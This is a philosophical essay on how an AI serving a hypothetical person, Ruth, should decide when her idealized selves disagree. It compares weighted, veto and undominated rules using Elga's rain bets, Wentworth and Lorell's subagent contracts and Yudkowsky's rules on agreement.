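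A defender of independence could reply that if the couple care about who else might have been lucky, we should count that as part of the outcome. Moving to Atlanta after Bob nearly got his dream job would then be a different outcome from just moving to Atlanta, and their choices wouldn't violate the axiom. But this makes the axiom much less demanding, because almost any apparent violation disappears if we describe the outcomes finely enough. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) takes the more direct view that pursuing one's ends well doesn't require independence.

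Some philosophers instead question the agreement condition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several who think unanimous preferences should bind us when they are about final outcomes but not about gambles. This view has some appeal in the case of Ruth's coin toss, which all her idealizations welcome although one will object to the result. An AI that followed only their agreement about outcomes would have to treat her illness if the alternative were doing nothing, but it could refuse to toss the coin. The theorem wouldn't apply to such an AI, because the proof relies on agreement about gambles.

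### Must a rational AI rank everything?

People disagree about which axiom is the weakest. *On The Independence Axiom* counts completeness among the three relatively uncontroversial axioms and focuses on independence, while Aumann singled out completeness as hard to accept. The best-known arguments for the axioms, called money pumps, are about agents who end up worse off after a series of trades, but there are other arguments for completeness.

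One argument is about the meaning of words like "better". In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) defend the principle that, roughly, of any two things that can be good at all, one is at least as good as the other. They hold that the same is true for "tall", "beautiful" and every other word of this kind. They argue that we need the principle to explain why certain inferences are obviously valid. The step from "this life is good and that one isn't" to "this life is better" looks like an example. In a companion paper, they draw conclusions about preference, belief and choice, and acknowledge that people who find those conclusions too strange may take them as reasons to reject the principle.

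If they are right, then research is at least as good for Ruth as community, or community is at least as good for her as research. But it could be vague which of these is true, or impossible for the AI to find out. The AI's ranking also needn't describe what is better for her. It can record only what all her idealizations prefer, and they clearly don't all prefer research to community or all prefer community to research.

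Another argument is that the AI must eventually do something, and whatever it does will reveal a ranking. DiGiovanni replies that you can rank options by their consequences only as far as you have reason to, and then choose on other grounds. For example, the AI could let Ruth choose between research and community because it is her life. That wouldn't imply that the AI thinks the life she picks is better.

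One could also try to elicit the AI's weights by offering it bets. Carlsmith imagines God offering you ice cream either if some claim is true or if he draws a red ball from an urn, and varying the proportion of red balls until you have no preference. That proportion is your probability for the claim. He thinks that anyone who makes such choices sensibly has to assign probabilities, or at least act as if they did. This method works well for uncertainty about a fact. But if Ruth's idealizations are all legitimate and none is uniquely correct, the claim that the research-first one is the correct one isn't true, and the AI should prefer any urn with a red ball in it. The same applies to the other two, so the bets would give all three idealizations a weight of zero.

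*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an essay from April 2026, makes a newer argument about stability. It considers a leader choosing a successor, under two assumptions. The first is that the leader's choices depend only on the gambles available. The second is that if some candidate would act exactly as the leader would in every situation, the leader's choice must lead to the same results as appointing that candidate. The essay proves that only expected utility maximizers satisfy both. The proof constructs two cases in which the leader faces the same list of gambles, but the like-minded candidate is at a different place on the list in each case. A leader who looks only at the gambles can't choose correctly in both cases unless it maximizes expected utility.

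An AI that follows the veto rule doesn't satisfy the first assumption, because it also considers which option is the default. This doesn't seem irrational, since it may matter to Ruth whether the AI changed her life or left it alone. The theorem is a bigger problem for an AI that follows the undominated rule and picks among the permitted options by a fixed method. Such an AI will sometimes appoint a successor who would pick differently. But if it chose research only because the rule allowed it, it has no reason to insist on a successor who would also choose research, as long as the successor rejects everything that all the idealizations reject. Ruth may have more reason to mind if she is already halfway through her training as a scientist when the new AI takes over.

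## Does refusing weights waste gains that every idealization wants?

An AI that looks for agreement one decision at a time can leave Ruth with a result that all her idealizations consider worse than another she could have had. It may turn down two changes that they would all welcome as a pair. Or it may make a series of permitted changes that leaves her in a situation they all consider worse than the one she started in. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a problem for imprecise credences, using the example of two bets on the weather.

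### Two bets on rain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines offering you two bets, one straight after the other.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---:|---:|
| First bet | −10 | 15 |
| Second bet | 15 | −10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

You care only about money, you know that both offers are coming, and you won't learn anything about the weather in between. If you take both bets, you gain 5 dollars whether or not it rains. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both. He doesn't think you have to take both, because someone who is confident of rain can expect more from the second bet alone. *Combining Bets* (2008), a blog post, also concludes that it can be reasonable to refuse either bet on its own but crazy to refuse both.

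Someone with a precise credence never refuses both bets. If her probability of rain is p, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The second has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose instead that her credence is the range from 10 to 80 percent. The expected value of the first bet then ranges from −5 to 12.50 dollars, and that of the second from −7.50 to 10. Many rules for imprecise credences, including Levi's and Walley's, let her refuse a bet whose range includes both positive and negative values, so she may refuse one and then the other.

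Some defenders of these rules accept that result. Levi sees no obligation to use the same probabilities in both decisions. Elga also quotes Teddy Seidenfeld, who held that someone who refuses both sides of a bet may be rational. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this position. He asks readers to picture someone who cares only about money, knows exactly what will be offered, and still turns down a guaranteed gain.

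### The same loss for Ruth

Suppose Ruth's AI can enrol her in a research course that would fill her evenings, and can then sign her up to help run a community kitchen, which would fill her weekends. Suppose also that we leave out the Ruth who moved back and forth, and that the score for both changes together is the sum of their separate scores.

| | Research-first Ruth | Community-first Ruth |
|---|---:|---:|
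| Course | 15 | −10 |
| Kitchen | −10 | 15 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

Under the veto rule, the AI refuses the course because the community-first Ruth objects, and then refuses the kitchen because the research-first Ruth objects. Ruth's life stays at 0 for both idealizations, although each would have preferred to have both changes. If the AI applies the undominated rule to each offer separately, it may accept both changes, but it may also refuse both.

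The weighted rule can't lead to two refusals. If the research-first Ruth has weight w, the course scores 25w − 10 and the kitchen 15 − 25w, and at least one of these is always positive. The AI therefore never chooses a result that both idealizations rank below another available one, but it doesn't always choose the result that benefits both. With w at 0.7, it accepts only the course, and the community-first Ruth ends up at −10.

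An AI that follows the veto rule could also get stuck after making only one of the two changes. Suppose it sees that the course and the kitchen are worth having together, and it starts with the course. Ruth's life now scores 15 for the research-first Ruth and −10 for the community-first Ruth. If the AI treats this as the new default, the research-first Ruth vetoes the kitchen, because it would lower her score from 15 to 5. The community-first Ruth, who agreed to the course only to get the kitchen, is then worse off than if the AI had done nothing. To avoid this, the AI has to treat the two changes as one option, or keep comparing them with Ruth's life before the course.

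### Swaps that lose ground

The undominated rule also lets an AI throw away something Ruth already has. Suppose she can have any of these lives, and starts with A.

| Life | Research-first Ruth | Community-first Ruth |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: a research post | 10 | 0 |
| B: a home in a close community | 0 | 10 |
| A⁻: the same post on slightly worse terms | 9 | −1 |

A and B are incomparable, so the AI may move her from A to B. B and A⁻ are incomparable too, so it may then move her from B to A⁻. After both moves she has her old post on worse terms, and both idealizations would prefer that she had stayed in A.

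The veto rule blocks the first of these moves. But suppose the second move would instead take her to an improved post, A⁺, with scores of 11 and 1. Both idealizations prefer A⁺ to A, and she can reach it only through B. An AI that applies the veto rule to each move separately still blocks the move to B, so she never reaches A⁺.

An AI need not make the bad swaps, since the undominated rule would also let it keep Ruth where she is. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Petersen, distinguishes between cases where an agent's preferences compel it to lose and cases where they merely allow it to. If the agent knows what each choice leads to, and its preferences contain no cycles with a strict preference in them, gaps in those preferences never compel it to lose, even if it never looks ahead. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, by Francis and Gustafsson (2025), also notes that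 money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. This is a fair defence of incomplete preferences, but it is less reassuring about an AI with power over Ruth's life, because she needs a rule that forbids such losses.

### Judging whole plans

The obvious remedy is to compare whole plans before taking the first step. The AI can accept both the course and the kitchen, only the course, only the kitchen, or neither. Both idealizations rank accepting both above accepting neither, so the undominated rule now excludes refusing both. It still permits the AI to accept only the course. Under the veto rule, accepting both is the only plan that may replace the default, because accepting either one alone takes one idealization below 0.

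Petersen proposes a rule of this kind called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable now. It rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier step, then picks any of the rest. The rule only breaks ties, so it never makes the agent act against a preference. Petersen proves that an agent using it never ends up with a plan that is worse than another it could have followed. This holds whether the agent reconsiders its plan at every step, predicts its own later choices, or sticks to its original plan. It also holds under uncertainty, but for an agent that keeps reconsidering, this requires that the chance of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

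Remembering past choices would be enough to prevent the loss in the second example. Once Ruth is in B, the AI can recall that she gave up A and refuse to settle for anything that both idealizations rank below A. But memory doesn't recover the missed gain in the first example. If the AI has refused the course and now refuses the kitchen too, Ruth ends up at 0 and 0, which the idealizations don't both rank below the course alone. To find the gain, the AI has to consider the course and the kitchen together.

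Elga anticipates these replies and rejects them. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence about rain. In one situation she has already refused the first bet, and in another nobody offered it to her. When someone offers her the second bet, she has the same beliefs and stands to win or lose the same amounts in both situations. Elga doesn't see how rationality could require her to take it in the first situation but leave it up to her in the second. He doesn't think an earlier plan to take it would explain the difference, because he finds a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational on its own but the sequence isn't.

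Another reply is that acting should narrow a person's credences. If you refuse the first bet, your range for rain shrinks from 10–80 percent to 60–80 percent, and you then take the second. Elga objects that you would also have to become confident of rain just because you had chosen to put on a rain poncho. Similarly, an AI that refused the course for Ruth would have to conclude that the research-first idealization deserves no more than 40 percent of the weight, even though it had learned nothing about her that could support this.

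The objection to narrowing is convincing, but the objection about Sally is weaker for an AI. Sally decides afresh each time, and Elga asks what reason she has at that moment to keep to her plan. An AI's designers, however, choose its policy beforehand. They can rule out a policy of refusing the course and then the kitchen, because another policy would leave Ruth with more according to both idealizations. Elga acknowledges that defenders of "resolute choice" reject his premise even for people, because people who keep to their plans often satisfy their desires better. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies more generally that Elga has not established his case.

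Elga later conceded that one rule escapes his argument. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) describes someone who judges each option by its lowest expected value across her range of credences and can predict her own choices. She sees that if she takes the first bet she will also take the second and gain 5 dollars for certain, and that if she refuses the first she will refuse the second too. So she takes both. However, this rule sometimes requires her to pay to avoid relevant information. An AI could apply the same rule to Ruth's idealizations, but to find the lowest score it would have to compare one idealization's points with another's, which the rules based on agreement don't require.

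### Does planning bring the weights back?

An AI that plans carefully might gradually fill all the gaps in its ranking and end up acting as if it had weights. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and answers it with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but that doesn't show that it preferred that one, because both were acceptable when it set off.

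A commenter on the essay objects that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The objection is partly right in Ruth's case, since an AI that arbitrarily picked a plan to make her a scientist would commit her to it for years. But a plan can also leave the choice between research and community to her.

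Options that nobody foresaw are harder to deal with. Suppose the AI moved Ruth from A to B without knowing that A⁻ would ever be available. When A⁻ turns up, the AI must keep her in B to avoid ever choosing something worse than what she once had. It therefore reliably chooses B over A⁻ even though they are incomparable. The essay shows that this effect has a limit. If the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to none outside it, the AI can still choose arbitrarily among at least one option from each group. Ruth's original four options form three such groups: treatment and doing nothing together, research alone, and community alone.

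Adding a disabling illness that every idealization scores at −8 would break this grouping, because the illness would be comparable with all four options. The essay also shows, without relying on the grouping, that choice stays arbitrary among mutually incomparable options as long as no option is better than any of them. This result still applies to treatment, research and community.

### Settling on one credence when acting

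The AI could instead adopt weights temporarily. The midpoint rule applies a version of this idea to credences, so that someone whose credence in a claim ranges from 10 to 80 percent bets as if it were 45 percent. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence that can't justify a credence of exactly 45 percent also can't justify valuing a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true at exactly 45 dollars.

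Sarah Moss has a more flexible proposal, which *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) explains and develops. You keep your imprecise credence, but when you act you "identify" with one precise credence in its range. No general rule determines which one, and you may identify with another later. People usually can't switch quickly or without effort, so someone who faces Elga's bets in quick succession will normally act on the same credence both times and accept at least one bet.

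Moss thinks someone who really does change her mind may reasonably miss out on a gain. In her example, your elderly mother will move in with either you or your sister, who lives in a distant city. You first decide that your mother would be happier with you, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets, which she would use, for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next morning you have second thoughts, although you have learned nothing new. Now you refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets, because you expect to be flying to visit her. The two trades together would have gained you a ticket, but Moss considers both refusals rational.

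Lennertz says that identifying with a credence is a kind of acceptance. To accept something is to take it for granted in a particular piece of reasoning, whether or not you believe it. A lawyer may accept for professional purposes that her client is innocent, and a builder may plan a project on the assumption that every subcontractor will charge the top of the estimated range. What someone accepts can reasonably depend on practical needs and vary between contexts. But Lennertz thinks that constantly and effortlessly switching what one accepts would be irrational even if it were possible, because acceptance is supposed to let a person deliberate and act.

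Either version could work for Ruth's course and kitchen. If the AI uses equal weights for both decisions, each change scores 2.5 and the AI makes both. But if it gives the research-first Ruth a weight of 0.3 when it considers the course and 0.7 when it considers the kitchen, each change scores −2.5 and the AI makes neither. People are slow to change their minds, which gives them some protection against this. An AI may not be slow to change, so its designers would have to decide how long it must keep a set of weights.

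They would also have to decide which weights the AI may accept. Lennertz allows people to accept a probability because it simplifies a calculation, or because a partner won't help to look for the keys otherwise. Those reasons seem harmless when someone is looking for her keys, but much less attractive when the result determines whether Ruth spends her weekends in a kitchen she might hate. While the AI keeps the weights, it is also following the weighted rule, so the doubts about where the weights came from apply again.

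### A committee that can sign contracts

The AI researcher John Wentworth once defended something very close to the veto rule. His essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but won't trade one for the other. He compares it to a committee that makes a change only if nobody objects. One member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushroom, so each blocks any trade away from their favorite. Wentworth argued that this agent doesn't waste resources, and that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles.

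Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that this was wrong. They imagine sharing a pizza when their tastes differ. These are their utilities for three of the toppings.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only trades on offer, they never get from mushroom to pepperoni. They could do better by signing a contract beforehand in which each gives up one veto.

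An example shows why they would both sign. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. With the contract, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

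The contract may need some randomness to be fair to both. If they are three times as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, David loses by giving up his veto completely, because his average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. If the contract instead cancels his veto with probability one third, trades into and out of anchovy balance, and the only net change is that a quarter of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. David's average then rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

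Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them, and that it becomes a utility maximizer once no such improvements remain. They present the argument as a sketch and point out several problems, including that the members have to agree about how likely the offers are, and that the members oddly think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they vote on a trade.

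The contract improves on a committee that votes on each trade in isolation, but an AI that compares plans can make the same improvement directly. In the simple case, "accept whatever trade comes" gives David and John more than "refuse every trade", so both would agree to it and the AI can adopt it without a general preference for pepperoni over anchovy. Petersen therefore rejects the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must follow inferior strategies.

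The course and the kitchen are a contract of the same sort, in which each of Ruth's idealizations gives up a veto in return for the other giving up one too. But both idealizations may prefer any of many contracts to no contract, and they may disagree about which is best. Wentworth and Lorell leave this as a bargaining problem, and Ruth's AI would face the same problem.

### The coin and the two boxes

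The gains so far came from combining several decisions, but a similar problem can arise with just one. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, starts with items that a person can't rank even after a small improvement to one of them, as with research and community. He says this attitude may amount to "tortured ambivalence".

Now suppose a fair coin flip determines which of A and B goes into the left box and which goes into the right. Someone then adds to the left box a bonus worth 1 point to each idealization. Given the earlier scores for A and B, the possible results are as follows, with the research-first Ruth's score first.

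| | Left box | Right box |
|---|---:|---:|
| The coin puts A in the left box | 11, 1 | 0, 10 |
| The coin puts B in the left box | 1, 11 | 10, 0 |
| Average before anyone knows | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |

Before anyone knows how the coin landed, both idealizations prefer the left box, by 6 to 5. Once they know, they disagree, because the research-first Ruth wants the box with A and the community-first Ruth wants the box with B. Should the AI take the left box because they agree now, or may it choose either because they are certain to disagree later?

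Full information seems to favour the second answer, which is awkward because idealizing people partly means giving them full information. A fully informed Ruth would know how the coin landed, so her idealizations would not share a preference for the left box. But Francis and Gustafsson show that deferring to informed preferences in this way is a mistake. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. You know that with full information you would prefer one of the bets to not betting. Not betting can still be right, since you don't know which bet that is.

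An AI can avoid the confusion by taking only Ruth's values from the idealizations and using its own information about the coin. Otherwise it would make the mistake in the cinema example, where a fully informed person has no wish to look up the session times.

Francis and Gustafsson also give a positive argument for the left box. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and consider four gambles on them.

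| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

You prefer an apple to poison, but when two states are equally likely, you shouldn't care which one gives you the apple and which the poison. So the first and second gambles are equally good. The second and third are equally good by the same reasoning about oranges and poison, and the third and fourth by another swap of apple and poison. The first gamble must then be as good as the fourth, which differs only in which state gives you the apple and which the orange. So you shouldn't care about that either, even if you can't compare apples with oranges.

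The same goes for A and B. The right box is as good as an imaginary box that contains A whenever the left box contains A with the bonus, and B whenever the left box contains B with the bonus. The left box is better than this imaginary box however the coin lands, so it is better than the right box too. This argument doesn't require weights or a ranking of A and B, but it assumes that when comparing two gambles, we can ignore any state in which they have the same result. Someone who drops the independence axiom may reject this assumption. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy every constraint that seems plausible, so we probably have to give up some intuition.

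An AI that ignores agreement about gambles would also have odd reasons to stay ignorant. Suppose the right box is the default and the AI follows the veto rule one step at a time. If it doesn't look, it may take the left box, which is worth 6 to each idealization. If it looks, one of them will always object to the left box, and it has to leave Ruth with the right box, which is worth an average of 5. Before the AI looks, both idealizations would give up anything less than a point to stop it from looking. The AI can avoid this by adopting the plan "take the left box whatever I see" before it looks.

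### Acts, gambles or plans

The AI should therefore look for agreement about plans, which are complete instructions for what to do in each possible situation. If it looks only for agreement about single acts, it will miss the course-and-kitchen pair and the route from A to A⁺. Must a plan be acceptable to every idealization however things turn out, or only on average?

Requiring every possible result to be acceptable would protect Ruth from the coin toss between research and community, which is sure to leave one idealization below the default. But it would also forbid her treatment if it had a 10 percent chance of complications, even though all three idealizations think the risk is worth taking. Almost anything the AI does for her has some chance of going badly, so it has to be allowed to take gambles that all the idealizations accept. If the designers want to rule out tossing a coin for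 her whole way of life, they need a separate reason, such as that the result would be hard to reverse.

Agreement about plans avoids waste only if the AI applies two tests. Every idealization must prefer the plan to the default, and they must not all prefer some other available plan to it. But the AI can't always know what will be available. Suppose it can enrol Ruth in the course today, and the kitchen will have a place for her later with probability q. If the AI enrols her now and adds the kitchen if it can, the research-first Ruth can expect 15 − 10q and the community-first Ruth 15q − 10. The community-first Ruth agrees only if q is above two thirds. If the AI can instead wait until it knows about the kitchen and then arrange both or neither, each can expect 5q. Both prefer this to the default, but the research-first Ruth would rather start now. When q is above two thirds, both plans pass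 both tests, so agreement doesn't determine which to follow.

Suppose the AI has enrolled Ruth in the course, the place in the kitchen is certain, and a choir unexpectedly invites her to join instead. The AI must compare the choir with the 5 and 5 that the current plan will bring, not with the 15 and −10 of her life at that moment. If the choir would leave the idealizations at 8 and 6, the AI may switch. If it would leave them at 12 and 4, the community-first Ruth can veto the switch, because she would get 4 instead of 5.

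## Which approach lets the AI do too much, and which too little?

An AI can do too much for Ruth by rebuilding her life for reasons she could fairly reject, and too little by not intervening while her illness gets worse. The weighted rule is more likely to make the AI do too much, and the veto rule is more likely to make it do too little, though a single extreme idealization can also make the AI do too little under the weighted rule.

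### More agreement to steer than to prevent

Yudkowsky proposed treating the two mistakes differently. His 2004 rules, written for an AI that serves all of humanity, require more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. The more narrowly the AI would steer the future, the more agreement it needs. A prediction that is uncertain, or about selves very unlike the present ones, loses weight faster when it calls for action than when it warns against something. In his cheesecake example, this favours protecting cheesecakes over promoting them. The strength and clarity of preferences also count, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60 percent.

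These rules would sometimes let an AI do more than the veto rule does. Suppose Ruth is about to sign a contract that binds her to a remote research station for 20 years. The research-first Ruth is delighted and the other two are horrified. Under the veto rule, the AI may not stop her, because signing is the default and one idealization prefers it. Yudkowsky's rules might let the AI stop her because the other two object. But his rules also need a measure of agreement, and counting two idealizations against one raises the question again of which procedures count as separate.

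Prevention can also turn into steering. If the AI blocks the research station, and then every other research job, Ruth will end up in the community because nothing else is left. Yudkowsky's rules limit this to some extent, since they require little agreement only when the AI rules out a narrow slice of the possible futures. He is aware of the danger, and one of the bad outcomes he mentions is that of the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots keep people from harm without regard for their liberty.

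Yudkowsky's rule that a young AI shouldn't guess applies when the extrapolation gives no clear answer. *SIAI CV critique* counts this as a way his proposal could fail, because a prediction covers many possible futures and no single collective wish may hold across them. Yudkowsky accepts that "humanity doesn't want anything in this sense" is a possible answer, and says that programmers must not force the AI to produce another. They may try only a few plausible definitions of "want".

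Yudkowsky demoted his rules on agreement before he finished the essay. He realized he had confused a good world to live in with a starting process for asking people what should replace it. If people must compromise on every change to the rules, they can hardly ever get rid of the compromise. He therefore warned against requiring "unrealistic unanimity" before people could move to better rules. Ruth could have the same problem. If all her idealizations must approve any change to the veto rule, one that likes the rule can keep it in force forever, even if the designers chose it badly. But a majority that can rewrite the rules is dangerous too. Yudkowsky admits that 80 percent of humanity might vote to shut out the other 20 percent, and two of Ruth's idealizations could vote to ignore the community-first one and send her into research.

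He is more relaxed about where the process ends. Different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and he would accept any of them if each is good enough. In a later remark about an AI that extrapolates one human, Yudkowsky says that it should act only on the parts of the result that cohere. If reflection could lead to several stable sets of values, or attractors, the AI should keep acceptable avenues open and not "try to decide itself". The two positions are compatible, because the designers can accept any good starting definition and still build an AI that lets Ruth choose among her possible futures.

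Arbital gives similar advice. If people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If it can't find agreement even about the paperclips, its designers probably chose a silly method of extrapolation and should rethink it.

The AI can easily leave a disagreement about pizza alone. Ruth's choice between research and community matters far more, and her options won't stay open on their own, because a research post has a closing date and friends drift away. To preserve both options, the AI would have to act on her behalf, and for each action it takes, some idealization of her may object.

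Yudkowsky also guesses that people would want the AI to satisfice, that is, to find something good enough across the whole spread of possibilities, even if it isn't the best decision for anyone in particular. Treatment fits this description, because all of Ruth's idealizations welcome it and none ranks it first.

### How unanimity leads to paralysis

Suppose that each idealization has a 95 percent chance of approving an act, independently of the others. Three idealizations will all approve it 86 percent of the time, 20 will do so 36 percent of the time, and 100 only about 0.6 percent of the time. For 100 idealizations to have an even chance of all approving, each would need to approve about 99.3 percent of the time. So under the veto rule, an AI with a large and varied admissible set would do almost nothing, even though each member of the set approved of nearly everything it proposed.

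The undominated rule, by contrast, lets the AI do too much. It rules out an action only if all 100 idealizations prefer the same alternative, which would hardly ever happen, so the AI could do almost anything.

But independence is an unrealistic assumption. Ruth's idealizations all started from the same woman, and they mostly welcome treatment for the same reason: being ill is unpleasant and gets in the way of whatever else she wants. Suppose that 90 percent of the acts the AI considers have a shared reason in their favour, so every idealization approves them, and that each idealization independently approves any other act with a probability of one half. Each still approves 95 percent of all acts, but now all 100 agree on about 90 percent of them.

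Idealizations can also share reasons to reject something. Carlsmith expects his possible idealized selves to disagree about a lot, but he thinks none of the remotely plausible ones would want him to devote his resources to torturing cats. He adds that a world created by any of them might be better, from his own point of view, than the one he would create without further reflection. Ruth's idealizations would also all reject some things, which gives an AI a list of things never to do to her. Carlsmith's point about better worlds is less reassuring for her, because the community-first Ruth thinks the research life would be worse than the life she has now.

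Shared reasons are common in medicine and much rarer in questions about how to live. An AI that followed the veto rule might therefore do a lot for Ruth's health but give her almost no useful career advice, and she might be quite happy with that.

Mistakes in predicting the idealizations make the paralysis worse. Suppose all 100 approve of an act, but the AI has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly predicting an objection from each. It will then refuse 63 percent of the time. If one idealization does object, and the AI has a 1 percent chance of missing that objection, it will wrongly go ahead less than 1 percent of the time. Errors of this kind mostly deprive Ruth of improvements and only occasionally expose her to harm.

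The designers might be tempted to try other admissible sets until they find one whose idealizations all agree. If ten unrelated sets of 20 idealizations each have a 36 percent chance of unanimity, at least one will be unanimous 99 percent of the time. The AI would then learn very little about Ruth from the agreement, which is a good reason for Yudkowsky's limit on the number of attempts.

Another remedy is to keep the set small. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* notes that adding probability functions to a set can only remove strict preferences, and therefore proposes ignoring any function that is less plausible than another available one. An AI that treated idealizations this way would drop the community-first Ruth as soon as it learned that loneliness had shaped her values. That would end many deadlocks, but it is a drastic response to a small difference in plausibility,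 and the AI would ignore her even if she foresaw a disaster.

### What one outlier can do

A large set is also more likely to contain an outlier. The fourth Ruth, who came to accept her illness, objected to treatment only mildly, but she could instead have hated it. Suppose she again has a weight of 0.01, and the AI can only treat the illness or do nothing. The other three idealizations contribute 0.33 × (4 + 3 + 5) = 3.96 to the score for treatment.

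| Fourth Ruth's score for treatment | Weighted score | Weighted rule | Veto rule |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| −1 | 3.95 | Treats | Refuses |
| −100 | 2.96 | Treats | Refuses |
| −1,000 | −6.04 | Refuses | Refuses |

The veto rule gives a mild objection the same force as horror. The weighted rule distinguishes them, but an idealization that the AI has almost dismissed can still decide the outcome if its score is below −396. Whether such a score is possible depends on the common scale. Variance normalization would remove the problem here, because with only two options it makes the gap between them equally large for every idealization. Treatment would then win by 0.99 to 0.01 however much the fourth Ruth hated it, even if she were right about a catastrophe.

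Under the weighted rule, an outlier can also force the AI to act. Suppose the fourth Ruth wants to fill the real Ruth's house with machines that run a computation nobody else understands. She gives this 10,000, and the others give it −20 each. Its weighted score is −19.8 + 100 = 80.2, so the AI builds the machines. The undominated rule would also permit this, since one idealization ranks it above everything else. The veto rule would not, because it lets an outlier stop the AI but not make it act. This is an extreme version of Yudkowsky's view that incomprehensible future selves should have more power to warn than to command.

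Arbital welcomes the influence of a strongly opposed minority when an AI serves many people. Most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that cares intensely should be able to prevent it. But a note that Yudkowsky added in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, describes how badly this can go. Suppose people are bargaining over the future, and a randomly chosen dictator will decide if they fail to agree. One percent of them would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the others, failing to agree is worth

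0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is worse than nothing. They would therefore give the 1 percent everything in return for a promise not to harm them. Ruth's idealizations probably don't include one that wants to torment her. Still, if her AI has them bargain, an outlier's power will depend heavily on what happens when they can't agree.

### Emergencies, permanent changes, small gains and information

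How much the rules differ depends on the kind of decision. In each row below, the AI can only act or do nothing, the three original idealizations have equal weights, and the scores are in the usual order.

| Decision | If the AI acts | If it does nothing | Weighted rule | Veto rule | Undominated rule |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Emergency surgery | −2, −1, −3 | −50, −50, −50 | Acts | May act | Must act |
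| A permanent brain implant | 20, 5, −15 | 0, 0, 0 | Acts | May not act | May do either |
| A slightly better flat | 2, 2, −0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | Acts | May not act | May do either |

All three rules let the AI save Ruth's life, though the veto rule doesn't require it. Yudkowsky expects the most agreement where the need is most obvious. He thinks even a rough extrapolation might be enough for what he calls "emergency first aid". For example, an AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of humanity would agree to something, even if it couldn't reliably predict any one person's answer. Ruth's AI doesn't have billions of people to average over, so it has to get each idealization right. If it wrongly predicts that one idealization would refuse the surgery, the veto rule will block the surgery and Ruth will die.

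The implant would permanently sharpen Ruth's concentration and dull her interest in company. Its weighted score is 3.33, so an AI that follows the weighted rule and must decide now will go ahead. If the weights are probabilities, and another year would reveal which idealization is correct, the AI could instead wait and skip the implant if the community-first Ruth turned out to be right. Waiting would be worth (20 + 5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 8.33, so the AI should wait if the delay reduces that value by less than 5 points. But if all three idealizations are legitimate, waiting will never reveal a single correct one, and an AI following the rule will go ahead with the implant today.

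The veto rule protects Ruth from the implant, but not from every permanent loss. If she will soon be too old to have a child, and her idealizations disagree about whether she should have one, an AI that follows the rule will do nothing. The rule counts inaction as safe, even though here it means she permanently loses the chance to have a child.

The veto rule looks worst in the case of the flat, which is a little quieter than her present one and a little further from her neighbours. Under the weighted rule, the AI would favour the move unless the objecting idealization had more than 95 percent of the weight. If 30 changes like this come up, and each idealization slightly opposes a different ten, refusing them all leaves every idealization 20 × 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 39 points worse off than making them all. The AI could avoid this loss by proposing all 30 as one plan, as with the course and the kitchen,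 but only if it foresaw them.

Whether the AI should gather information depends on how it will use that information. Under the weighted rule, Ruth's trial month in a close community was worth about 3.5 points. Now suppose the AI follows the veto rule, and the month will give it good grounds to drop either the research-first or the community-first idealization. If it drops the research-first Ruth, it will arrange community, which the other two both prefer to the default. If it drops the community-first Ruth, it will arrange research. If p is the probability that it will arrange community, the month is worth 12 − 17p to the research-first Ruth and 18p − 6 to the community-first Ruth. Both accept the trial only if p is between about 0.33 and 0.71. Otherwise, the one that expects to lose will veto it.

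It seems perverse to let an idealization's veto block evidence against it. The designers could exempt inquiry from the veto, but they would have to limit the exemption, because taking up a month of Ruth's life and reading her diary are both significant interventions. The undominated rule isn't much help either, because it would let the AI run the trial or skip it.

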